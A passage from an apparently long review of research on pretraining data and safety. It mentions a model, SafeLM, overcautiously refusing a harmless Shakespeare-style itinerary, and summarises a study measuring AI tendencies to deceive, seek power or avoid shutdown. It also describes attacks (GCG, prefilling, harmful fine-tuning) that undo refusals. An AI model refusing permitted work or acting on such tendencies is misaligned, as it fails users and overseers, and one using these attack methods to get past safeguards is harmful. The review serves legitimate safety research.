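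Such an overlap wouldn't by itself explain the gap between the models. Each head outputs 64 numbers, according to the dimensions Li and colleagues give, so a probe with 64 weights fitted to about 7,200 statements can't memorise many of them. Both models could also benefit from the overlap.

A milder problem remains even if no statements are shared. A direction computed from ToxiGen should suit ToxiGen's topics and style better than those of other text. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of examples can matter. For each of two chat models, it computed refusal vectors from seven datasets, using the same method and number of examples. It then measured the share of prompts that each vector could switch from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, at some strength. That share ranged from 73% to 99% in Tülu-3-8B and from 67% to 96% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.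 These experiments concern refusal, so they don't measure the size of the effect for toxicity, but they suggest that relying on one dataset is risky.

The subject of the added text may matter too. Posts on /pol/ are full of hostility to several of the minority groups in ToxiGen, so the model may have learned more from them about that kind of toxicity than about the other kinds in *RealToxicityPrompts*. If so, the benefit of adding toxic text depends on how well it matches the harm a developer wants to prevent. Computing a direction from other toxic comments and testing it on both sets of prompts would show how much of the ToxiGen result still holds.

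### Instructions, fine-tuning and preference training

The other methods in the table don't use a direction computed from ToxiGen, so they are a useful check. The written instruction barely changed the C4 model's *RealToxicityPrompts* score but cut the exposed model's from 46.1 to 24.8, with no change in loss. The size of this drop exaggerates the benefit because the exposed model started much higher, but it also ended 6 points lower than the C4 model, and 3 points lower on ToxiGen.

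Supervised fine-tuning on general instruction datasets gave the exposed model an advantage of only about 2 points over the C4 model on each test. To produce that advantage, fine-tuning first had to undo the effect of the 4chan posts. It lowered the exposed model's ToxiGen score by 12 points, compared with 2 points for the C4 model.

The results for DPO are much stronger. Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a set of preferred and rejected answers that isn't specifically about toxicity. The C4 model scored about the same after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning. The exposed model ended 11 points lower than the C4 model on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, and its loss was only 0.02 higher.

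| Share of 4chan posts | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

This is arguably the study's best evidence for the graded version. Scores on both tests improve with exposure up to a point, at nearly constant loss. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, DPO on the exposed model also scored far better than steering the C4 model (13.0 against 20.4), at almost the same loss. One possible explanation is that DPO, which has been found to work through many small shifts along a toxicity direction, is more effective when the model separates toxic from harmless text more clearly. Li and colleagues didn't examine the DPO models' activations to test this.

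### Labels as an alternative

Developers can also keep toxic text and mark it as toxic. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, introduced two ways of doing this. They cut a large corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each with Perspective and put a label in front of some of them:

- MEDA adds a number, "toxicity: 0.5" for samples scoring at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" for those scoring below 0.1.
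- INST adds a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post".

They left some samples in each range unlabelled so that the model would also learn from plain text. When using the finished model, the user puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt. Across four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, INST lowered the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 61%, while replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones lowered it by 17%. Most of INST's benefit depended on using the label in the prompt. INST also slightly improved the models' ability to detect social bias.

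In experiments by Li and colleagues, INST scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. MEDA scored 22.0 and 28.3, with a loss of 2.71. Weak steering of the exposed model outperformed both on each test, with lower loss. Li and colleagues conclude that adding toxic text gives a better trade-off than adding labels.

That conclusion depends on which corpus they labelled, which they don't specify. If it was C4 alone, few of the training passages were marked as toxic, and the model had little chance to learn what the label meant. In the corpus used by Prabhumoye and colleagues, about 4% of samples scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. A fair comparison would add the labels to the mixture with 10% 4chan posts, so that both models trained on the same toxic text but only one had the labels. Labelling methods have also developed since 2023. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo,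 Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, pretrained a model on 844 kinds of label through a separate input channel.

### The adversarial test

Li and colleagues also tested whether exposure to toxic text in pretraining protects a model against deliberate attack. They tried 200 harmful requests using GCG, a method that needs access to the model's weights and searches for prompts that draw out a harmful answer. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests with the C4 model and 82% with the model exposed to toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

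The last two figures correspond to 92 and 77 successful attacks out of 200. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 7.5 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time. If both models were given the same requests, comparing the results request by request could be more precise, but that would require the individual outcomes.

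The comparison also uses the same steering strength for both models, and strong steering damaged the exposed model more. A model that is worse at writing in general is also worse at writing instructions for a crime, so some of the apparent protection may come from this damage. The test shows that steering against toxicity can roughly halve the success of an attack in either model, but it offers little evidence that exposure to toxic text strengthens this effect.

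### What else could explain the results

Because the amount of C4 stayed constant, the models given 4chan posts also trained on more tokens overall, up to 25.7 billion in the largest mixture. Li and colleagues compared MMLU scores at equal token counts, but they don't report steering results that way. The extra training probably isn't the main cause of the difference in steering, since the 10% model was slightly worse than the C4 model at predicting ordinary web text (2.62 against 2.60).

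The posts are also informal, argumentative and full of slang. A control model trained on C4 plus polite posts from another forum would show how much these features contribute. Without that control, we cannot rule out that the added text helped by making the corpus more varied, or by giving the model a sharp contrast between two styles of writing.

Style may not be the full explanation. Castillo and colleagues describe a model trained on two sources as estimating which source a text comes from and averaging its predictions accordingly. If steering or DPO only made the exposed model treat its text as not coming from 4chan, its output should have become about as toxic as that of the C4 model, which scored around 41 on ToxiGen and 31 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. It became much less toxic than that, even with a written instruction, which seems less likely to overshoot than strong steering. Some of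 what the model learned from 4chan must therefore have helped it avoid the kind of toxic text found in C4. What helped could still be a representation of formality as easily as a concept of toxicity.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of social bias in small models, includes a suitable control. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but didn't reduce bias to the same extent, so the reduction was due to the toxic text and not to the smaller corpus. The study measured bias without any steering. Its result is therefore compatible with that of Li and colleagues, whose model trained on toxic text was also worse before they intervened.

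Li and colleagues chose the 10% share based on the ToxiGen results, then used the same test to compare that model with the alternatives. Picking the best of several mixtures this way tends to overstate its advantage, especially with two training runs for each. This effect is probably too small to explain a gap of 11 or 12 points, but the exact optimum is uncertain, and 10% and 15% were almost equal after DPO.

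The experiments are also weak evidence about large models. Li and colleagues describe a network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the same dimensions as GPT-2 medium. Such a network would normally have fewer than half a billion weights, so either those dimensions or the name Olmo-1B must be wrong. Either way, the models are tiny by current standards and were trained on about 20 billion tokens, while large models train on trillions. Even a small percentage of toxic text in trillions of tokens would give a model far more examples than the whole 4chan portion did here. In the fact-counting study, larger models also seemed to need fewer examples to form a usable representation. This suggests that the best share of toxic text for a large model is lower than 10%, and possibly no higher than what web text already contains.

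Leaving harmful text in a corpus is different from adding a forum known for it, and the difference matters for the practical version of the claim. If the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues is typical, ordinary pretraining text is closer to the 5% mixture than to the 10% one. Their 4% figure isn't strictly comparable, though, because it counts long samples with a high toxicity score. With DPO, the model trained on the 5% mixture was still 5 points less toxic than the C4 model on ToxiGen and 10 points less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

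### Responses since 2025

No one seems to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment, either at the same size or with a larger model. Later papers mostly cite it to support or contrast with results from other kinds of experiment.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes its findings as consistent with those of Li and colleagues. It found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. Many of these documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and then decides against it, so they present the harmful option together with the reason for rejecting it. Such documents are very different from raw insults, and the paper still leaves a role for filtering out especially harmful examples.

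*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the hypothesis applies only to propensities such as toxicity, which would reconcile these results with the paper's own success in filtering out biological knowledge. That restriction would limit the practical advice even if the toxicity results hold up in larger models.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing low-quality pages improved their models on most tasks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), however, finds that sufficiently large models can extract useful information from very noisy data, and that with enough computation no existing filter is likely to beat unfiltered web text. Keeping toxic pages may therefore do less harm to large models' abilities. But the study is about ability, and it doesn't show that those pages make a model easier to control.

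Li and colleagues were partly motivated by the earlier finding that DPO bypasses a model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if later training can't erase that capacity, developers might as well strengthen the model's grasp of toxicity so that it can be suppressed more reliably. But the finding also points to a risk they didn't test, because a capacity that training has only bypassed can come back. Anyone who has the weights of the model exposed to toxic text can leave out the steering, and then has a more toxic model than the one trained on C4.

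*DANGERLENS* (2026) offers a small-scale example of this with fine-tuning. It compared models with half a billion weights that went through the same safety training, some of which had first seen harmful examples. After safety training, both groups almost never gave harmful answers. After further training on 200 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 25.4% in the models with earlier exposure and 18.5% in the others. The gap was 4 percentage points with 400 examples and 7 with 600, after subtracting the small difference between the groups at the start. These are averages over three runs, and exposure in fine-tuning may have different effects from exposure in pretraining. Still, the exposed models were easier to make harmful again, and no one has run the corresponding test on the 4chan models.

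Developers can also try to reduce toxicity during pretraining. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a given behaviour, to find the tokens that make a model toxic. It suppresses their effect while the model trains. The reported toxicity is up to 10 times lower than in models trained without this step, and up to 3 times lower than with methods such as DPO. But the DPO models in this comparison weren't pretrained on extra toxic text, and Li and colleagues found that DPO works best after such pretraining.

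## Filtering, rewriting and labelling harmful text

The 4chan experiment varied how much raw abuse a model was trained on. Developers can also rewrite a harmful document so that it explains the harm, or keep the document and attach a warning. If a model learns what harm is as well from explanations or labelled documents as from raw text, developers could remove the raw text even if the graded version of the claim is right.

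### Replacing harmful text with explanations

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared these options in models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on about 600 billion tokens. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then used two cheaper classifiers to score the whole corpus. When the two disagreed, they took the higher score, so as to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then produced three kinds of replacement text:

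- **Rewritten pages:** Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they kept their facts but explained what was harmful. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- **Refusals:** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives reasons.
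- **Moral education:** Llama turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

All the models then had similar post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured the attack success rate (ASR). From the third row onwards, each row of the table adds something to the one above.

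| Pretraining text | ASR after maths fine-tuning | Average score on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + harmfulness tags | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone left the model five points easier to misuse than training on the raw corpus did. Maini and colleagues say this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it.

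These rates come from models that had been through the extra round of maths training. Maini and colleagues report that all the models had an ASR near zero just after safety tuning, though they also write that the maths training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put it at about 10% beforehand. Someone who used the models before the maths training would have noticed much less difference between them. So the table shows how well refusals survive further training, not how easily a developer can steer a model in the first place. It matters whether refusals survive, because customers often fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

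Much of the corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that its makers had already selected for educational value, so even the raw version contained little that resembled 4chan. Pages with scores of 1 to 3 must have included much ordinary writing about crime, racism and war. Training only on the safest pages excluded that writing along with anything truly harmful. The resulting model's higher ASR may therefore mean that a model needs training text *about* harmful subjects, rather than abuse or instructions for crimes. The five-point gap between the two training runs could also be partly due to chance.

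The third row is harder to reconcile with the practical version of the claim, because the model trained on explanations in place of the harmful pages did better than the model trained on the raw corpus. But Llama, a chat model with its own safety training, wrote the explanations, so the new model may have picked up Llama's careful manner as well as an understanding of harm. Training a model on the same amount of harmless text rewritten by Llama would show how much of the benefit comes from that manner alone. The refusals and the moral education are even less informative about representations, because they directly teach the behaviour that the test measures.

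Rewriting can reduce toxicity too. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the toxic passages in a corpus and rewrite only those, preserving their meaning. This lowered GPT2-XL's probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18, and they report similar benefits for three models with about 7 billion weights.

### Harmfulness tags and Safe Beam Search

The model in the last row of the table was also trained with labels. Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random positions in text their classifiers had flagged as harmful, about one for every 20 tokens, and never in safe text. They apparently left the wording of the tagged passages unchanged. If so, the model with the lowest ASR was trained on raw harmful text as well as explanations of it.

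A network that predicts this training text well will give the warning token a probability of about 5% inside a harmful passage and close to zero elsewhere. The probability therefore indicates how strongly the model classifies the text as harmful. It works much like a linear probe on the model's final activation, except that pretraining itself fits the probe, using billions of tokens of labelled text.

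Safe Beam Search uses this reading while the model writes:

1. Keep several unfinished answers, called beams, and extend each one with its most likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half of the answers with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the ones the model considers most likely, and repeat.

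Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the warning token's probabilities are 4%, 0.1%, 3% and 0.2%. The search drops the first and third candidates and ranks the second highest, although ordinary decoding would have favoured the first. The method always discards half the candidates, so it works only if the model proposes at least one safe continuation.

Adding the tags only during fine-tuning was much less effective, with an ASR of about 30% after the maths training. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn to associate the tag with harm during pretraining. However, the model tagged in pretraining also saw far more tagged text, so the timing, the amount of tagged text, or both could explain the difference.

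### When in pretraining to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing directly, using the same data and model size. They trained three models on only the safest text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then added the rewritten pages, refusals and other safety data. They trained a fourth model (100%) on only the safest text throughout.

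Before post-training, the fourth model was the least safe under ordinary decoding, which supports the earlier finding that safe text alone is poor preparation. But none of the four models was trained on the raw corpus, so the experiment doesn't show whether raw text is better than filtered text, only that filtered text is better with explanations and refusals than without them.

The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, and starting at about 20% was best after maths fine-tuning. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning was usually best. But against GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix to make a model comply, Safe Beam Search worked much better when starting after 20% or 60%.

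Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the final layer to separate safe web pages from harmful ones. Without tags, an earlier start made the two slightly easier to separate. The effect was larger with tags, and the model trained with them from the beginning separated the pages most cleanly. This is some of the best evidence for the graded version in a real language model, because the same change in the training data improved the probes and, in most tests, the steering.

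Two things weaken this evidence. First, Safe Beam Search steers by the tag, so we would expect more practice with the tag to improve it, and Sam and colleagues didn't try adding a direction to the activations. Second, starting earlier also meant more safety data in total. They note that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, but this applies more to ordinary decoding than to the probe results, which were consistently better with an earlier start.

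A clearer internal separation of safe and harmful text made a model easier to steer with a method that used that separation, but didn't by itself make the model behave better. The models with the cleanest separation were not the safest under ordinary decoding.

### Inferring harmful answers from safe facts

A filter can remove every harmful sentence and still leave facts from which a model can work out a harmful answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and the outcomes they cause, some of which are harmful. A statement can run forwards, from drug to outcome ("drug B leads to heart failure"), or in reverse ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The researchers count only reverse statements about harmful outcomes as harmful, because a poisoner could use them to choose a drug, while a patient might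 have good reason to ask about a drug's side effects.

They trained small models with 135 million weights on different versions of this world, then taught them to refuse requests for ways to cause harm. All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then attacked the models in two ways, by prefilling the first word of an answer and by fine-tuning them on harmless questions.

| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
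|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| All statements about harmful outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful reverse statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful reverse statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model was never trained on the statement that heart failure can be caused by drug B. But it had learned that drug B leads to heart failure, and it had learned to answer reverse questions about harmless outcomes, so it could combine the two. Rewriting did worse than removal here, presumably because a warning about a drug still names the drug. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, rewriting did better than removal. The difference makes sense if rewriting teaches a model how to regard a harmful subject but also preserves the facts, which is a problem when an attacker wants the facts themselves.

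Removing every mention of harmful outcomes stopped both attacks, but general accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall occurred because the test includes questions about the harmful side effects, which this model had never read about. If those made up a third of the questions, getting them all wrong would by itself lower the score from 73.5% to 49%. The lower score fairly measures what a doctor or patient would lose, but it doesn't mean that filtering damaged the model's ability to reason about the remaining facts.

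MedSafetyWorld is therefore better evidence about knowledge than about steering. Li, Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether the filtered models represented harm differently, and their world has far fewer connections between facts than medicine does. Filtering real biological knowledge raises the same problem on a larger scale.

### Safety reflections

The last row of that table is Li, Tang and colleagues' own method. They divide each training document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". They insert this label, called a safety reflection, after the segment. An unsafe label comes with the end-of-text token, so the model also learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, and the finished model writes its own labels as it answers.

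This method and the harmfulness tags both add labels to the text. A harmfulness tag can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, even before the harmful part, whereas a reflection always comes after the segment it labels. The model can therefore act on the reflection without a special search method, although it may produce a sentence or so of harmful text before it stops.

To test the method on ordinary text, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They added reflections in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table gives the share of answers that complied with a harmful request. The two GCG columns use different sets of requests.

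| Reflections added in | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Before post-training, reflections in the pretraining data lowered the share of harmful prompts that the model completed from 9.9% to 2.9%. After ordinary post-training, which contains no reflections, they no longer helped and made one of the attacks more successful. These models had presumably learned to answer without reflections. Most of the improvement came from including reflections in post-training, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by about 40% to 80%.

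All four models were trained on the same web pages, so the extra benefit from pretraining came from the labels, not from additional harmful text. The labels also improved recognition of unsafe answers. The model trained on reflections throughout caught 91.2% of them, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on reflections only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Models from 135 million to 4 billion weights showed the same pattern, but the gap in recognition was smaller in the larger ones. Large models may be able to learn to tell safe from unsafe answers well enough from post-training alone.

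The protection lasts only while the developer controls the model. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that attackers could fine-tune it only through the developer's service, where the developer could mix in 30 examples with reflections and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With both precautions, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 7%. Without them, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised it to 79.5%, and fine-tuning on harmless examples raised it to 20.8%.

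They also tested SafeLM, the finished model from *Safety Pretraining*. Like their own models, it refused nearly all direct requests, but prefilling and GCG often succeeded, and fine-tuning on harmful examples raised its ASR above 75%. Safe Beam Search lowered this only to somewhat over 60%. SafeLM was also overcautious. It refused to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, saying that this was not "culturally appropriate". Maini and colleagues had found no such overcaution on their own test of harmless requests that sound harmful.

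### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tested how filtering and adding text affect a different kind of harm, an AI system's tendency to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model they removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, together about 9% of the corpus. For two others they kept everything and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the corpus, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other.

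Each test question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad course of action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the first group of questions, but not about those in the second. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
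| Unfiltered, bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first and third models had little overall preference for either option on the first group. Filtering helped considerably here, whereas in *Safety Pretraining* it did harm. But this study measured whether a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave badly, while *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a model helps a user who behaves badly. A model can easily learn to make that prediction from stories about AI, and removing the stories makes the prediction less likely without removing the model's general understanding of deception.

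Adding good examples worked even better, and filtering as well brought little further benefit. The effect lasted through post-training. When both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

Before post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on the first group of questions. After post-training it did better, with or without the instruction. The 4chan experiment showed the same pattern in a smaller model and for a different harm. This gives the graded version some support, but each condition had only one training run, and nobody probed the models to see whether a clearer representation was responsible.

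Timing seems to matter too. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of base training, some of the models stayed worse after post-training. Exposure to bad behaviour may therefore help only if enough other training follows it, and may do lasting damage if it comes late. Good examples helped whether they were added late or throughout. When they were added in the last 1% of training, models made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, close to the 13.2% when ten times as many were added throughout.

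Many of the good examples show an AI system rejecting a harmful option, so they are closer to the rewritten pages of *Safety Pretraining* than to filtering. They slightly lowered average scores on seven ability tests, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Penalising toxic tokens

*IF-GUIDE*, which uses influence functions to find toxic tokens, leaves them in the corpus but trains the model not to imitate them. It marks the tokens that contribute most to toxic continuations, compared with harmless ones, and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. Training then minimises

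loss = −(sum of log p over unmarked tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over marked tokens)

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The first part is the usual loss. The second falls as the marked tokens become less likely, so the model learns to predict the ordinary text and to avoid the toxic words in it. The researchers used λ = 1.

They trained several models on a billion tokens of web text, repeated four times, and had each one complete prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* 25 times. The results below are for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights.

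| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing pages with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Removing pages a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Penalising toxic tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| Penalising toxic tokens, then DPO | 4.8% | 22.6 |

Penalising the tokens reduced toxicity much more than removing whole pages did, even though those pages stayed in the training data. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 22.2 instead of 18.7, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 5.3% to 4.5%. Applying the penalty to an already trained model reduced toxicity by a similar amount and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, so pretraining may not be the best time to apply it.

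The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the network. They took 426 prompts for which the ordinary model's next word was toxic, and applied the model's output step to each layer to see which words were likely at that point. In the ordinary model and the DPO model, toxic words became likely from about layer 10. In the penalised model, their average probability did not exceed 0.4% at any layer. The researchers conclude that the penalised model doesn't encode toxic representations.

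Their next experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. They computed a toxicity direction by subtracting the mean final-layer activation on harmless prompts from the mean on toxic prompts. Pushing the ordinary model's activations along this direction made its output more toxic. In the penalised model, the same push had no effect, and pushing the opposite way made the output toxic for every prompt. The penalised model must still distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones, and a toxic prompt seems to move its activations in the direction that suppresses toxic words.

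A developer who used the usual method of subtracting the toxicity direction would therefore make this model far more toxic. The sign of a steering direction depends on how the model was trained, so having a representation doesn't guarantee that subtracting it will help. The experiment also shows that anyone able to change the activations could still make the model produce toxic text. However, the model did resist GCG better. The attack produced toxic output from a penalised model with 410 million weights 22% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% for the ordinary and DPO versions.

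### Raw, labelled or explained

None of these studies suggests that a model needs to read raw, unmarked harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, explanations of harmful subjects led to a lower ASR than the raw pages they replaced. In MedSafetyWorld, the best model overall had read only the filtered text with reflections, and no harmful reverse statements. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a 1% share of documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect than the same share about bad behaviour.

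The case is better that a model needs to encounter the *concept* in some form. In two studies, the model trained only on the safest pages did worst, and labels improved both recognition and control. These results fit the graded version if "exposure" includes text that describes or labels a harm. That would also explain why the 4chan posts helped, since the forum's unmistakable style may act as a crude label for its toxic text.

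It is still unclear whether raw harmful text adds anything once a model has the labels or explanations. The harmfulness tags and *IF-GUIDE* both relied on raw harmful text with a signal attached, and nobody has compared this with attaching the same signal to milder text. Explanations written by a polite chat model may also fail to show how real abuse is worded. A model that has seen slurs only in essays about racism might miss a veiled insult on a forum, just as probes trained on one kind of deception often miss others.

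Repeating the 4chan experiment with three versions of the same posts would do much to answer the question. One model would be trained on the unchanged posts, another on the posts with labels, and a third on explanations of the posts. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of probes on each model, and each model's toxicity after ITI and DPO at equal loss. So far, studies of rewriting and labelling have measured attacks and refusals, and apart from Sam and colleagues' probes, they provide little information about the models' internal representations.

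Even if explanations clearly worked better, raw harmful text might still be needed elsewhere. The classifiers that choose the pages and the language models that rewrite them probably learned about harm from ordinary web text. Rewriting moves the exposure from the new model to an older one, much as steering by an outside score leaves a separate classifier to judge toxicity. That could still be a good arrangement, because the developer can keep the older model private and release only the new one.

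### What developers do

At least one developer combines light filtering with extensive post-training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text. It then trained a separate copy of the model to handle harmful requests and merged that copy's behaviour into the final model. The copy's training included harmless requests that sound harmful, to discourage needless refusals. On the company's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The company plans to add pretraining filters for individual harms.

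## Removing a whole domain of knowledge

A field such as virology is easier to isolate than insults or lies, because most of its content comes from documents that a classifier can find. Insults and lies use words and situations that appear throughout ordinary text. If a model always had to learn about a subject before a developer could steer it away from that subject, removing a whole field from pretraining should make the model harder to steer away from that field. The strongest evidence against this comes from an experiment on medicine.

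### Taking medicine out of the training text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford wanted to study the removal of dangerous knowledge, but the models they could afford to train were too small to have much of it. They used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and compared three ways of filtering:

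- **Document filtering** drops every page that a classifier rates as medical.
- **Loss masking** keeps all the text but leaves medical tokens out of the loss. The model reads these tokens as context but never practises predicting them.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a marker for hidden text, so the model doesn't read it either.

Suppose a page about gardening recommends gloves because soil can carry tetanus. Document filtering would probably keep the whole page, while token removal would hide "tetanus" and keep the advice about gloves. Pages that mix medical and other text are common. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens on the pages that the document classifier flagged were not medical.

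Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. In this experiment, training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation rose roughly with the square of model size. Since √7,000 is about 84, the 1.8-billion-weight model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights.

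The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. But filtering had to start early. In smaller models, delaying it by 40% of the training run made it about ten times less effective.

### Refusing questions the model can't answer

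Rathi and Radford then tested whether they could still control these models on medical questions. They first trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

In the second test, which was closer to what a developer would do, researchers fine-tuned chat versions of the largest models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary instructions normally. On new questions, the model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary instructions. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health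 questions.

A model with very little medical knowledge learned to avoid medical questions better than a model that had read about medicine throughout pretraining. This result held across three refusal training runs with different random seeds. If models generally needed exposure to a subject to learn to avoid it, the model that had read about medicine should have done better.

The doubled refusal rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the unfiltered model can't have refused more than half of the health questions. Chat models normally learn a simple rule like this more reliably, so longer refusal training might have closed the gap. The failure of document filtering also depended on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary instructions, and it refused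 health questions only slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Token removal kept its advantage with both forms of refusal.

Both versions control the model by fine-tuning. Neither shows whether adding a direction to the activations would work equally well.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford attribute their result to familiarity. After token removal, a model can learn when to refuse by distinguishing tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which is easier than learning what medicine is. A word such as "catheter" stands out because the model has almost never trained on it.

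The same shortcut wouldn't work for toxicity. A filtered corpus still contains most of the words that appear in insults, but in harmless sentences, so the familiarity of the words doesn't help the model identify toxic text. It has to use the way a sentence combines them. This would explain why toxicity probes were slightly less accurate in the model trained without 4chan posts, even though filtering out medicine did little damage to control.

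The ranking of the three methods mostly fits this explanation. Token removal gives the model almost no training on medical words, and it produced the best refusals. Loss masking keeps those words in the model's input, and its refusals were close to those of the unfiltered model. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered across other pages, which makes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar less clear. But Rathi and Radford proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't obviously explain why the document-filtered model improved so much with a refusal token.

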